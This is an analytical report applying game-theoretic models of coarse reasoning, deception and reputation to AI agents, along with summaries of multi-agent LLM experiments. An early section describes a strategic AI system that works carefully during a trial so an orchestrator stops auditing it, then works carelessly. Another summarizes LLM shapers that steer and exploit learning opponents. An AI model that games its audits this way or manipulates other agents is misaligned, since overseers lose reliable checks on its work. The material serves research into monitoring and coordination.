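Column can keep its expected loss over the two rounds to 7.8 by choosing L with probability 4/9 in each round. In Ettinger and Jehiel's equilibrium, it loses 10.

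Half of the Row players are coarse and always play U. The other half are fine and play U in the first round and D in the second. Column knows that the coarse type always plays U and that the fine type plays it half the time, but not that the fine type switches. Column plays L in the first round. After seeing U, it puts the chance that Row is coarse at 2/3 and the chance of U in the second round at 5/6, so it plays R. The true chance of U is only 1/2, and the fine Row player wins 7 by playing D.

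In the usual theory of reputation, a player benefits from convincing others that it will keep acting in a certain way. Such a commitment doesn't help in a zero-sum game, because an opponent who understands the player's strategy can always secure the value of the game. A reputation helps the player here because it gives the opponent a false belief about what the player will do.

### Passing a trial period

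The 2005 paper includes a monitoring game that fits an orchestrator taking on a new system. The orchestrator gives the system one trial job, then decides whether to audit the next two. Careful work on the trial is worth 1 to the orchestrator. With audits, those two jobs are worth 2 in total. Without audits, they are worth 0 in total if the system does neither carefully, 2 if it does one carefully and 3 if it does both carefully. All the systems prefer to be careless unless the orchestrator audits them.

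| Type of system | Share | Trial job | Orchestrator's response | Next two jobs | Careful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 2/3 | careless | audits | careful | 2 of 3 jobs |
| Strategic | 1/3 | careful | does not audit | careless | 1 of 3 jobs |

Short-sighted systems do not see that the trial affects the audits. The orchestrator knows each type's overall record, but not when the careful work happens. A careful trial raises the orchestrator's estimate that the system is short-sighted, and therefore mostly careful, from 67% to 80%. Skipping audits then appears to be worth 2.02, slightly more than the 2 it would earn with them. So the orchestrator stops auditing exactly the systems that exploit the lack of audits. It earns 1.67 on average, but would earn 2 by auditing every system.

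Jehiel analyzes a longer version, in which a probation period is followed by a much longer period of employment. When both periods are long, a patient employee can avoid being monitored later by working hard only about half the time during probation.

In this model, fine employers can help or hurt coarse ones, depending on how many fine employers there are. Fine employers monitor everyone after probation, so patient employees who work for them build up better records. A few fine employers help the coarse ones, because a patient employee then has to work harder during probation to pass as the other type. But if nearly all employers are fine, the records show nearly everyone working hard, so the coarse employers stop monitoring anyone.

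### The 20-period experiment

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to send Moscow accurate information. The aim was probably to keep Moscow's trust until a false message could do the most damage. Ettinger and Jehiel's *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016) describes a laboratory game with the same structure. This report uses their final results, which they published in 2021.

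A sender and a receiver play for 20 periods. In each period, a computer picks a state *s*, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and shows it only to the sender. The sender reports a state, truthfully or not. The receiver then chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1 and learns the true state. The payoffs are

receiver: *w* × (1 − (*a* − *s*)²); human sender: *w* × (*a* − *s*)²,

where the weight *w* is 5 in the fifth period and 1 in every other. The receiver does best by moving away from the reported state by exactly the probability it assigns to a lie. If the report is 1 and the receiver sees a 10% chance of a lie, it should choose 0.9. The distance between the report and the receiver's choice therefore measures distrust.

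In the baseline treatment, each session had ten receivers, eight human senders and two machines that always told the truth. Human senders had to lie 9, 10 or 11 times but could choose when. The experimenters told receivers how common the machines were and that human senders lied about half the time, but not that these senders gained by misleading them. Participants played five rounds of the full game and were randomly rematched before each round. Across all treatments, 417 people, mostly students, took part in 23 sessions in Paris.

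Ettinger and Jehiel looked for a particular *deceptive tactic*, in which the sender tells the truth for four periods and lies in the fifth.

### What four truths imply

Suppose a coarse receiver believes that human senders lie half the time in every period. A human would then get through four periods without a lie with probability 1/16. After four truths, the receiver puts the probability that the sender is human at

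0.8 × 1/16 ÷ (0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2) = 0.2.

Since it expects a human to lie half the time, it expects a lie with probability 0.1.

Now suppose that a quarter of the human senders use the deceptive tactic and the rest lie at random. Out of 100 senders, 20 are machines, 20 are strategic and 60 lie at random. On average, 3.75 of the random liars tell the truth in the first four periods by chance, so 43.75 senders reach the fifth period without a lie. The 20 strategic senders then lie, along with half of the 3.75. That makes 21.875 liars out of the 43.75, so the true probability of a lie is 0.5.

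These figures agree with Ettinger and Jehiel's Proposition 2, which describes an analogy-based sequential equilibrium in which a quarter of senders and a quarter of receivers are of the fine type. Coarse receivers' distrust falls from 0.4 in the first period to 0.1 in the fifth. Fine receivers imitate them for four periods to avoid revealing their type, then raise their distrust to 0.5. A sender who uses the tactic earns 3.71 over the first five periods, while one who lies earlier earns between 2.28 and 2.36. Calculating these payoffs from the distrust levels of 0.1 and 0.5 reproduces the numbers in Ettinger and Jehiel's proof.

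Against a sender who uses the tactic, a coarse receiver earns 4.59 in the first five periods. It could have guaranteed 6.75 by ignoring every message and always choosing 0.5.

The tactic cannot be so common in a sequential equilibrium, where receivers know how senders time their lies. If every human sender used it, receivers would trust them fully for four periods and then expect a lie with probability 0.8. The senders would earn only 0.2 over the five periods, while any one of them could earn 3 by lying immediately. In equilibrium, senders therefore vary the period of their first lie so that every timing they use earns the same. In the baseline, 14% use the tactic. Receivers' distrust falls from 0.39 to 0.08 over the first four periods and jumps to 0.35 in the fifth.

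### What senders and receivers did

The table compares the share of human senders who used the deceptive tactic with the two predictions. The coarse model predicts just over a quarter because a sender who lies at random produces the same pattern one time in 32.

| Treatment | Sequential equilibrium | Coarse model, 25% fine | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| 10% machines instead of 20% | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
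| Fifth period worth ten times the others | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

In the baseline, the tactic was common and profitable. Senders who used it earned 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier (the experiment multiplied all payoffs by 100). In a sequential equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

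Deceivers made up about 22% of all senders and machines 20%, so a receiver who had heard four truths faced roughly an even chance of a lie. Average distrust among these receivers was about 0.29, down from 0.33 in the first period. They were clearly too trusting, but less so than in the coarse model, which predicts an average of 0.2. Once receivers had caught a sender lying, their distrust averaged 0.475, close to the 0.5 that both theories predict.

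Individual receivers differed in the way the coarse model predicts. Ettinger and Jehiel examined 212 cases in which a receiver had heard four truths. In 57% of them, trust kept rising through the fifth period, as it would for a coarse receiver. In 24%, trust rose for four periods and then fell in the fifth, as it would for a fine one. Receivers whose trust fell had expected earnings of 695 points over the first five periods, against 615 for those whose trust kept rising. The gap is almost exactly the 80 points that the model predicts.

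The treatment with a weight of ten is less favorable to the coarse model than Ettinger and Jehiel suggest. The observed frequency of the tactic was 19%, close to the sequential equilibrium's 18%. They stress instead that the tactic became less common when the weight was raised, whereas sequential equilibrium predicts an increase. But the coarse model predicts no change, so it does not explain the fall either. Ettinger and Jehiel tentatively suggest that the higher stakes drew receivers' attention to the fifth period.

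Both theories fail when the game ends after the fifth period. Only 5% of senders used the tactic, close to the 3% expected if they all lied at random. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that their model does not explain this result and suggest that people may reason differently in the simpler game.

Baseline receivers became more suspicious after being deceived, but not simply from playing more rounds. In the last two rounds, 30% of receivers who had already met a deceiver became suspicious in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who had not. The share of receivers whose trust kept rising was 56% in both the first two rounds and the last.

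Receivers who knew the senders' payoffs learned faster. In that treatment, the tactic earned about 380 points in each of the first two rounds, while other timings earned 298 and then 257, but it had no significant advantage in the last three rounds. Ettinger and Jehiel consider their theory best suited to inexperienced receivers who rely on aggregate statistics. An AI agent that keeps no memory between tasks would remain such a receiver unless its records showed when the lies occurred.

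### Other explanations for the results

Ettinger and Jehiel chose the 25% share of fine players to fit the baseline senders, so the match between 27% and 28% is weak evidence for the model. The receivers provide a better test, because the same 25% is close to the 24% of them who became suspicious in the fifth period.

The experimenters also told receivers the class average, which was that human senders lied half the time, and the quotas made this true. The experiment therefore shows how people reason from an average they already have, but not that they would have averaged over periods if they had seen detailed records.

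One alternative is *level-k* reasoning, in which each player best-responds to an opponent who reasons one step less. In the version Ettinger and Jehiel consider, the simplest senders lie at random and the simplest receivers believe everything. Senders one step up use the deceptive tactic, and receivers one step up behave exactly like coarse receivers. The theory therefore explains much of the same behavior, but it also predicts that more sophisticated receivers will expect every human sender to lie in the fifth period. With 20% machines, their distrust after four truths would be 0.8, and the data do not show such receivers. Receivers may instead have misjudged the share of machines. In a sequential equilibrium, though, even receivers who misjudged it would become more suspicious in the fifth period, and most did not.

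### Steering an opponent that learns

Research on AI agents that influence others over time has mostly concerned *opponent shaping*, which means training one agent to influence how another learns. Early work used reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. A 2018 method called LOLA updates an agent by accounting for its opponent's next learning step. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other did, when they repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. A 2022 method, M-FOS, removed these limits by treating the opponent's whole learning process as a longer game.

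In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the approach to language models. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, which chose each move by producing a single token. A *naive learner* received the rules and the moves from the previous round. After every 20-round episode, it updated its weights to earn more, treating its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. A *shaper* also received a running count of all outcomes so far. It updated its weights only after five episodes, to maximize its total payoff over all of them. It could therefore learn to accept a lower payoff early on if this changed the other model's behavior to its advantage.

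Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of models with five random seeds, then had each pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and averaged a payoff of 1 per round. A shaper paired with a naive learner steered the learner into behavior the shaper could exploit. Shapers also exploited naive learners in Matching Pennies and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve. Shaping can also help both sides, and it improved joint results in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where both players gain most if both take the riskier option.

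The shaper exploited learning in general, not class averages. Each naive learner had a single opponent and no statistics about types, and the shaper gained by changing the learner's weights. A deceptive sender in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment behaved like a machine for four periods, which exploited receivers' accurate statistic about human senders as a group without needing to change it. But the naive learner and the coarse receiver both mistakenly treat an opponent's behavior as constant when it changes over time.

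An experimenter could test whether a sender can exploit a model's use of class averages by keeping the model's weights fixed and giving it the correct average lie rate for each type of sender. One version of the records would also show when the lies occurred, and the other would not. If the model trusted a sender after four truths only when the timing was missing, that trust would be due to the class average. Fixed weights would also prevent an opponent from shaping the model in the way Garcia Segura and colleagues studied, although the opponent might still influence it through the text of their interaction.

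## When coarse classes cause miscoordination and when they prevent it

A deceptive partner benefits from the mistake it causes, but when two agents want to match each other's actions, a wrong forecast leaves both worse off. In some games, though, agents that forecast a partner's actions from the average for its class coordinate better than agents that forecast each partner correctly.

### Two conventions

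When 60% of drivers always keep right and 40% always keep left, a coarse agent matches only the majority. But some partners may adapt. Suppose coding agents exchange files containing dates, and 54% of a class always write the day first, 36% always write the month first, and the other 10% choose according to what they expect. If these adapters are coarse, each expects between 54% and 64% of the class to write the day first, whatever the other adapters do, so they all write the day first and always match each other. When two fine adapters meet, each could settle on either format, so they may match no more often than if each tossed a coin, which is half the time.

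The fine adapters still do better overall. They match all the partners with fixed habits and so succeed at least 95% of the time, compared with 64% for the coarse adapters. Class averages have an advantage only when each side is waiting to see what the other will do.

### Two populations that divide the world differently

Agents can also miscoordinate because they use different classes. In the beauty contest that Jehiel and Weber analyze, each of two players sees a fundamental value *θ* and chooses a number *a*. Each wants its number to be close to *θ* and close to the other player's number *a*′, and its loss is

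(1 − *r*) × (*a* − *θ*)² + *r* × (*a* − *a*′)²,

where *r* is the weight on matching. For example, two agents might each document half of a software project. The fundamental is the amount of detail the project needs, and *r* is high if the halves have to be consistent.

Fine agents both choose *θ* and lose nothing. Coarse agents sort the possible values of *θ* into classes and expect the average action in the class. If everyone uses the same partition, the average action in a class equals the average fundamental in it, and each agent plays

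(1 − *r*) × *θ* + *r* × (class mean of *θ*).

Let *r* be 0.9 and let *θ* be spread evenly between 0 and 1. One population divides the range at 0.5 and another at 0.3. The table shows what happens when *θ* is 0.4.

| Dividing line | Expected action of partner | Own action | Loss with a partner from the same population | Loss with a partner from the other population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.002 | 0.118 |
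| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.005 | 0.122 |

Agents from the same population match each other exactly but miss the fundamental. Agents from different populations also miss each other by 0.36, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. The last column describes first encounters, in which each agent still relies on averages from its own population. Over all values of *θ*, four-fifths of the loss from mismatching comes from values between 0.3 and 0.5, which one population classes as low and the other as high.

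Neither population has a reason to change its classes. With the line at 0.5, actions in the low class range from 0.225 to 0.275 and those in the high class from 0.725 to 0.775. With the line at 0.3, the ranges are 0.135 to 0.165 and 0.615 to 0.685. In both cases, every action is much closer to its own class's average than to the other's, so an agent that re-sorts the records gets the same two classes.

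Jehiel and Weber prove that a partition that sustains itself in this way at one value of *r* also does so at any higher value, and that almost any partition works when *r* is close to 1. With two classes and evenly spread values, their condition allows only a dividing line at 0.5 when *r* is 0, lines between 0.375 and 0.625 when *r* is 0.2, and any line once *r* reaches 0.5. As agents care more about matching each other, they can therefore settle on a wider range of partitions, including more that don't match a stranger's.

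A fine agent that visits either population can fit in by playing 0.2785 in the first and 0.6025 in the second, with a loss below 0.005 in each. It needs to know which population its partner comes from, but not how that partner differs from others in the population. Classing opponents by population is therefore enough here, provided that the agent does not also pool situations too coarsely.

### Averages that decide whether everyone invests

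A class average can also remove uncertainty about which equilibrium to play. In Weber's investment game, two groups have the same list of member characteristics, and each member plays with the member of equal rank in the other group. Each pair has a return *R*. A player that stays out gets 0. A player that invests gets *R* if its partner invests and *R* − 1 if its partner stays out, so its expected gain is *R* minus the probability that its partner stays out. Each player knows its partner and the return, but uses the other group's average to forecast whether the partner will invest.

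Suppose each group has four members. The top pair invests regardless of what it expects, because its return is above 1. That pair already makes up a quarter of each group, so the third pair puts the chance that its partner stays out at 75% or less. The same argument applies to the pairs below.

| Pair | Return if both invest | Highest possible forecast that the partner stays out | Lowest expected gain from investing |
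|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.01 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.7575 | 75% | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.2525 | 25% | 0.0025 |

The only equilibrium is for everyone to invest. With fine agents, each of the lower three pairs would have two equilibria, one in which both players invest and one in which neither does. In the lowest pair, staying out would be the natural choice for a player with no idea what its partner will do, since investing loses about 0.25 on average if the partner is equally likely to invest or stay out.

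The result depends on averaging over people the player cannot meet. Weber compares it with a game in which players do not know which member of the other group they will face but correctly forecast how those they might meet will behave. Full investment is an equilibrium of that game for every distribution of pairings, but so is an outcome in which someone stays out. Whenever the two top players meet each other, nobody else can meet them, so their investment reassures the others much less.

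The same mechanism can prevent investment. If the four returns are −0.01, 0.2425, 0.495 and 0.7475, the lowest pair always stays out. The second pair then puts the chance that its partner stays out at 25% or more, which exceeds its return, so it stays out too. The third and fourth pairs then stay out for the same reason. In the only equilibrium nobody invests, although the best pair could have earned 0.7475 each by investing, as fine agents could.

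For full investment to be the only outcome, the pair ranked *k*th from the bottom out of *n* must have a return above *k*/*n*. The margins in the table are small. If the third pair's return fell from 0.7575 to 0.74, there would be one equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which only the top pair does.

Pooling can also help when agents cannot be sure that their messages have arrived. Suppose two agents gain by switching to a new data format together if a test passes, which it seldom does, and an agent that switches alone loses more than it would gain from a joint switch. Only the first agent sees the result. If the test passes, their systems send confirmations back and forth until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. This is the electronic mail game, in which fully rational agents never switch, however many messages arrive. If the first agent's message goes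 unconfirmed, the message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so the first agent does not switch. The second agent is then unwilling to switch after receiving only one message, and the same reasoning applies to every later message.

Jehiel and Koessler's *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations* characterizes the partitions that allow agents to coordinate in this game. It follows from the definition of an ABEE that pooling all the occasions on which the test passed is one partition that works. If both agents switch whenever they know that the test passed, the second agent switches on 99% of these occasions. The first agent expects that rate even when its message goes unconfirmed, so it switches as long as the loss from switching alone is less than 99 times the gain from a joint switch.

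### Teams that do better with wrong forecasts

In Weber's other application, a manager forms two-person teams from the members of two departments. Each worker gets a bonus of 1 if the team's task succeeds, and the chance of success is

*κ* × (*e* + *e*′ + *t* × *e* × *e*′),

where *e* and *e*′ are the two efforts. Because *t* is positive, a worker's effort achieves more when the partner also works hard. The worker's best effort is (1 + *t* × expected effort of partner) ÷ *c*, where *c* reflects the cost of effort to that worker. Workers forecast colleagues in their own department individually and use the average for the other department.

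Let *κ* be 0.25 and *t* be 0.5. Each department has two workers with a cost of 1.5 and one with a cost of 3. The manager pairs the two low-cost workers in each department with each other, and the two high-cost workers with each other. The low-cost workers each exert an effort of 1, and their tasks succeed 62.5% of the time. Each high-cost worker expects their partner to exert 0.82, the average effort in the partner's department, and therefore exerts 0.47. If they forecast each other correctly, they would each exert 0.40. Their mistake raises their task's chance of success from 22% to 26%.

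They benefit from this themselves, each expecting 0.18 instead of 0.16 after the cost of effort. Each loses about 0.001 through misprediction, which it could recover by easing off, but this is small compared with what it gains from its partner's extra effort.

Weber proves a similar result for large organizations. It requires that the two departments be of equal size, that their cost distributions approach the same smooth distribution, and that nobody's effort reach its upper limit. In the best assignment, nearly all workers below a certain cost work within their department and nearly all those above it work across departments. More tasks succeed than would under the best assignment if all workers forecast their partners correctly. With *t* at 0.5 and costs spread evenly from 1.5 to 3, the cutoff is about 2.1, and average effort rises from 0.611 to 0.625.

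This works only if the manager knows the workers' costs and the average exceeds what the actual partner would do. The workers' efforts must also be complementary, because if a partner's hard work made one's own less valuable, workers who overestimated their partners would do less.

### Cooperation in long games

Jehiel finds that simple pooling can produce early cooperation followed by opportunism at the end, in both the centipede game and a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

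The number of players who reason this way matters. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) mixes coarse and fine players in a centipede game with *K* moves. Each pass adds *g* to the total payoff, but a player that passes just before its opponent stops gets *ℓ* less than if it had stopped first. Players know which kind of opponent they face, and the first mover is chosen at random. In the equilibrium with the most passing, which the paper focuses on, a coarse player passes until the last move. A fine player stops just before a coarse opponent would, and stops immediately against another fine player.

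With *K* = 10, *g* = 1 and *ℓ* = 2, average earnings over the two roles are as follows.

| | Against a coarse player | Against a fine player |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse player earns | 4.5 | 3 |
| Fine player earns | 5.5 | 0 |

If the more successful kind of player spreads, neither kind can take over completely. A lone coarse player among fine players earns more than they do, because they get nothing from each other, and a lone fine player exploits a coarse population. The mix is stable when coarse players make up 1 − *ℓ* ÷ (*g* × (*K* − 2)) of the population, which is 75% here, and both kinds then earn 4.125. This result requires at least four moves and *g* above 2*ℓ* ÷ (*K* − 2).

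The benefit disappears in a variant called the dollar game, in which the player that stops takes everything. Passing no longer leads to an outcome that both players prefer, and He and Libgober show that fine players earn more whatever their share of the population. Even the ordinary centipede game has equilibria in which coarse players stop immediately and never learn that opponents would have passed.

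### Whether a wish to agree favors fewer categories

The coarse agents discussed so far were either given their classes or settled on them while trying to predict well. In *Categorization and Coordination*, Daskalova and Vriend (2020) ask whether agents might prefer fewer categories because they want their predictions to agree, even when extra categories take no extra effort to use. They show that this wish can favor fewer categories in a stochastic environment, but not in a deterministic one. In an earlier version, Daskalova and Vriend (2014) emphasize that coarse categories can be optimal when past experience is limited.

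For example, suppose two orchestrators predict the delivery rates of two equally common kinds of agent, whose true rates are 70% and 90%. Each orchestrator has its own record of 10 jobs with each kind. They can use a separate category for each kind, or each can pool its 20 jobs into one category.

| Categories | Average squared error | Average squared gap between the two predictions |
|---|---|---|
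| Both use two | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Both use one | 0.0175 | 0.015 |
| One uses two, the other one | 0.015 and 0.0175 | 0.0325 |

Two categories give more accurate predictions, but one category halves the gap between the orchestrators' predictions because pooling reduces the noise in each record. If the orchestrators care equally about accuracy and agreement, both do better with one category. However, neither should switch alone, since that would increase the gap, so choosing the categories is itself a coordination problem. If outcomes had no noise, two categories would give both orchestrators the same correct predictions, and pooling would have no benefit.

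### What happens when AI models work together

Experiments on teams of AI models show plenty of miscoordination, but a failed task does not show that an agent forecast its partner badly. The agent may have lacked the skill for its part of the task, or the two agents may have misunderstood each other. Measuring how well each agent performs alone helps to determine whether lack of skill caused the failure.

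In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden and had to agree on every move. Working alone, most models could at least partly solve the mazes, even when the information was split over two maps. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

In one failure, similar to the problem of the two date formats, two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other read the column first. The start and goal each had equal row and column numbers, so those coordinates did not reveal the mismatch. One sentence defining the coordinates would have prevented this failure of communication. It also shows that two copies of a model do not necessarily adopt the same convention.

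Davidson and colleagues found that who spoke first had a large effect on performance. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. In the transcripts, o3 tended to define a coordinate system when it opened the conversation but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it went second. In another test, a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak agents that then worked without o3.

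The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents were the same model than when they were different models, after adjusting for strength and other factors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1. These results would fit agents that expect partners to behave like their own family, as in the two beauty-contest populations. Another possible explanation is that models from the same family write in ways that each other can follow. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to be an exception. It scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-4.1 than either of those models did with a copy of itself, though the differences were within the margin of error.

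Skill at the task also did not guarantee skill at coordination in a newer test. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) placed teams in a survival game where some tasks require agents to act together or hand work over in time. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for coordination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%, respectively. Teams that combined different models made more progress on ordinary tasks than single-model teams but coordinated less well.

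Of these results, that loss of coordination most resembles what different partitions would produce, but poor forecasting is only one possible cause. Tessera and colleagues found that communication contributed most to coordination, and that information about the game also mattered. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when also given the coordination rules and cues about particular targets. An agent that does not know that a task needs two agents will fail at it even with a perfect forecast of its partner.

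*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents that add different features to the same software. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicts between their edits but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues attribute the failures to poor communication, broken commitments and wrong expectations about the partner.

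*AECP* (2026) defines the last category, expectation failure, more narrowly than misprediction by class average. It occurs when an agent has been told of its partner's plans or changes but does not build them into its own work. A coarse agent in Jehiel's sense would ignore this partner-specific information, but so would an agent that lost track of a long conversation. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the agent acted on what is typical of such partners or on no consistent forecast at all.

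Sometimes a partner's lack of skill is clearly what limits coordination. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a strong and a weak model together can do worse than two weak ones, partly because the weak model struggles to follow complex guidance. A better forecast of the weak model's behavior would help only if the strong model then gave simpler guidance.

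Other mixed teams pool answers instead of matching actions, and differences between their members can be useful. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) warns that a team of the most accurate models may be redundant because the models share blind spots. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models from the same family agreed more with each other than with models from other families in every combination tested. This agreement would help two agents that need to pick the same convention, but it makes pooling their answers less useful.

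Mixing models does not always improve a team's performance. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten agents, five from each of two models, debated their answers. The mixed team did worse than the better of the two single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. On one set of math problems, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone. On the same problems, Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0%, compared with the 39.3% and 20.7% they scored separately. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents shared their findings through a common hub, and every model in the mixed teams improved, the weaker ones most. These teams gained from new information, so their improvement is only weak evidence about whether their members could predict each other.

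A cleaner test would not require skill or communication. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses simple one-round games with no messages or history, but the same model plays both sides. An experimenter could run such games with different models, show each agent its partner's individual record and the class average, and ask for a forecast before each choice. If the agents understood the payoffs but failed to coordinate because their forecasts followed the class average rather than the partner's record, the coarse class would be the cause.

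### Conditions under which coarse classes hurt or help

Coarse classes lead to worse coordination when:

- partners in one class follow different fixed conventions, and the agent could have told them apart;
- agents from populations with different partitions meet, and matching matters much more to them than the fundamental does;
- the group's average makes joint action look too risky to pairs that would gain from it;
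- one player can gain only at the other's expense, as in the dollar game, so that continued trust only benefits whoever stops first.

They lead to better coordination when:

- correct forecasts would leave several equilibria, and enough members act the same way regardless of what they expect to tip the rest towards a good one;
- efforts are complementary, and the class average is higher than the actual partner's effort would otherwise be;
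- continued cooperation raises both players' payoffs quickly enough to outweigh the risk of a late betrayal, and fine agents are not too common;
- agents with separate, limited and noisy records want their predictions to agree, and all of them use the same coarse categories.

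## How language models classify other AI systems

A language model that expects every partner to behave like models from its own family would be using a coarse class, but the results of joint tasks cannot show whether a model has this expectation. Simple games in which the experimenter describes the opponents provide clearer evidence. A language model fits the theory only if it makes one forecast for all members of a class, the forecast matches their average behavior, and the model chooses the best response to that forecast.

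### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which every player names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, they average 50, so the best guess is 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason that far guesses 22.2, and one who expects them to take that second step too guesses 14.8. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, since 0 is the only number equal to two-thirds of itself. Kim notes that people most often guess between about 22 and 33.

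Kim tested 28 models (13 from OpenAI, 10 from Anthropic and 5 from Google), ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three versions of the prompt differed only in whether they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, giving its reasoning before its guess, for 4,200 trials in total.

By Kim's criteria, 21 of the 28 models adjusted their guesses to the kind of opponent. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AI models and AI models like themselves. Kim sorts all 28 into three profiles.

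| Profile | Models | Median against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Nash convergence (e.g. o1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 12 | 12.5 to 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded differentiation (e.g. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 9 | 14.9 to 22 | 1 to 15 | 0 to 11 |
| Absent or anomalous (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku) | 7 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |

The last group is mixed. Three models had the same median guess against every type of opponent: 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 Nano. Two others, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Lite version, guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, but Kim puts them in this group because their medians rose again when the opponents were "like you". Ignoring the "like you" condition, 23 of the 28 models guessed lower when their opponents were labeled "other AI models".

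### What the AI models would really have guessed

A player who guesses 0 in a large group acts as if the others will average 0. Kim's appendix gives every model's mean guess against "other AI models", so readers can check whether that expectation was right.

| Group of AI players | Average guess | Best guess against them |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 models | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| All except GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku | 6.2 | 4.1 |
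| The 21 models that adjusted to the opponent | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| The 12 models with a median of 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If each of the 28 models entered its mean guess, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with 5.25. OpenAI's o1, which guessed 0 every time, would come 20th. With medians instead of means, the best guess falls to 5.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wins. A guess of 0 is roughly right only in a group of the 12 models that usually guess 0.

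The models did better with humans. A guess of 20 is the right response to an average of 30, which is within the range that Kim gives for the most common human guesses. This may be because economists have published results on how people play this game for three decades. A model could have learned the human average from its training data, which would contain much less about how AI models play.

The models in Kim's experiment had no record of other models' guesses and received no feedback, so their forecast for AI opponents can't have come from experience during it. The label seems to lead them to presume that AI players are rational. In the theory's terms, this presumption is a stereotype rather than a class average, even though the models apply it to a whole class.

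The presumption that other models will guess 0 could still become accurate. The average guess should fall as older models drop out of use, and if every model guesses 0 because it expects the others to, the presumption is correct. An agent that learned from experience would also end up guessing 0, because once everyone knows the true average and responds to it, everyone makes the same guess, which can only be 0.

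That result holds however the agents sort their opponents, because a player in a large group needs to know only the overall average. An agent that sorts opponents coarsely therefore does as well as one that sorts them finely, as long as its average is correct. Researchers can use the game to test whether an agent's forecast is calibrated, but not whether the agent treats different opponents alike. Kim's prompts also gave the models no way to tell one AI opponent from another.

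### Self-awareness and simpler explanations

Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, which here means the ability to adjust one's reasoning to the type of opponent, not consciousness. In this interpretation, the 21 models rank themselves as most rational, other AIs next and humans last.

Most of the evidence concerns the difference between humans and AIs, so it is of little use for learning how a model sees itself. To count as self-aware, a model has to guess lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs. A model that had merely absorbed the idea that computers are logical and people are not would meet both conditions. Kim makes the same distinction in the paper's introduction, calling the belief that AIs are more rational "a general stereotype" and reserving "genuine self-awareness" for reasoning about one's own decisions.

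The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is more relevant, but the effect there is small. Only 8 of the 21 models had a lower median guess for "AI models like you", and the medians fell by an average of 1.15 points. The mean guess was lower for 20 of the 21. Kim points out that the game may hide a larger effect, since 12 of the models already had a median of 0 and could not go lower.

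Even a real drop may not mean that a model considers itself superior. Without ranking the players, a model could reason that those like itself will all choose the same number. Each of them would have a reason to go lower than any number above 0, so the model guesses 0. An experimenter could test this explanation by describing the opponents as copies of one another but not of the model being tested. If guesses fell just as far, the drop would not depend on the phrase "like you".

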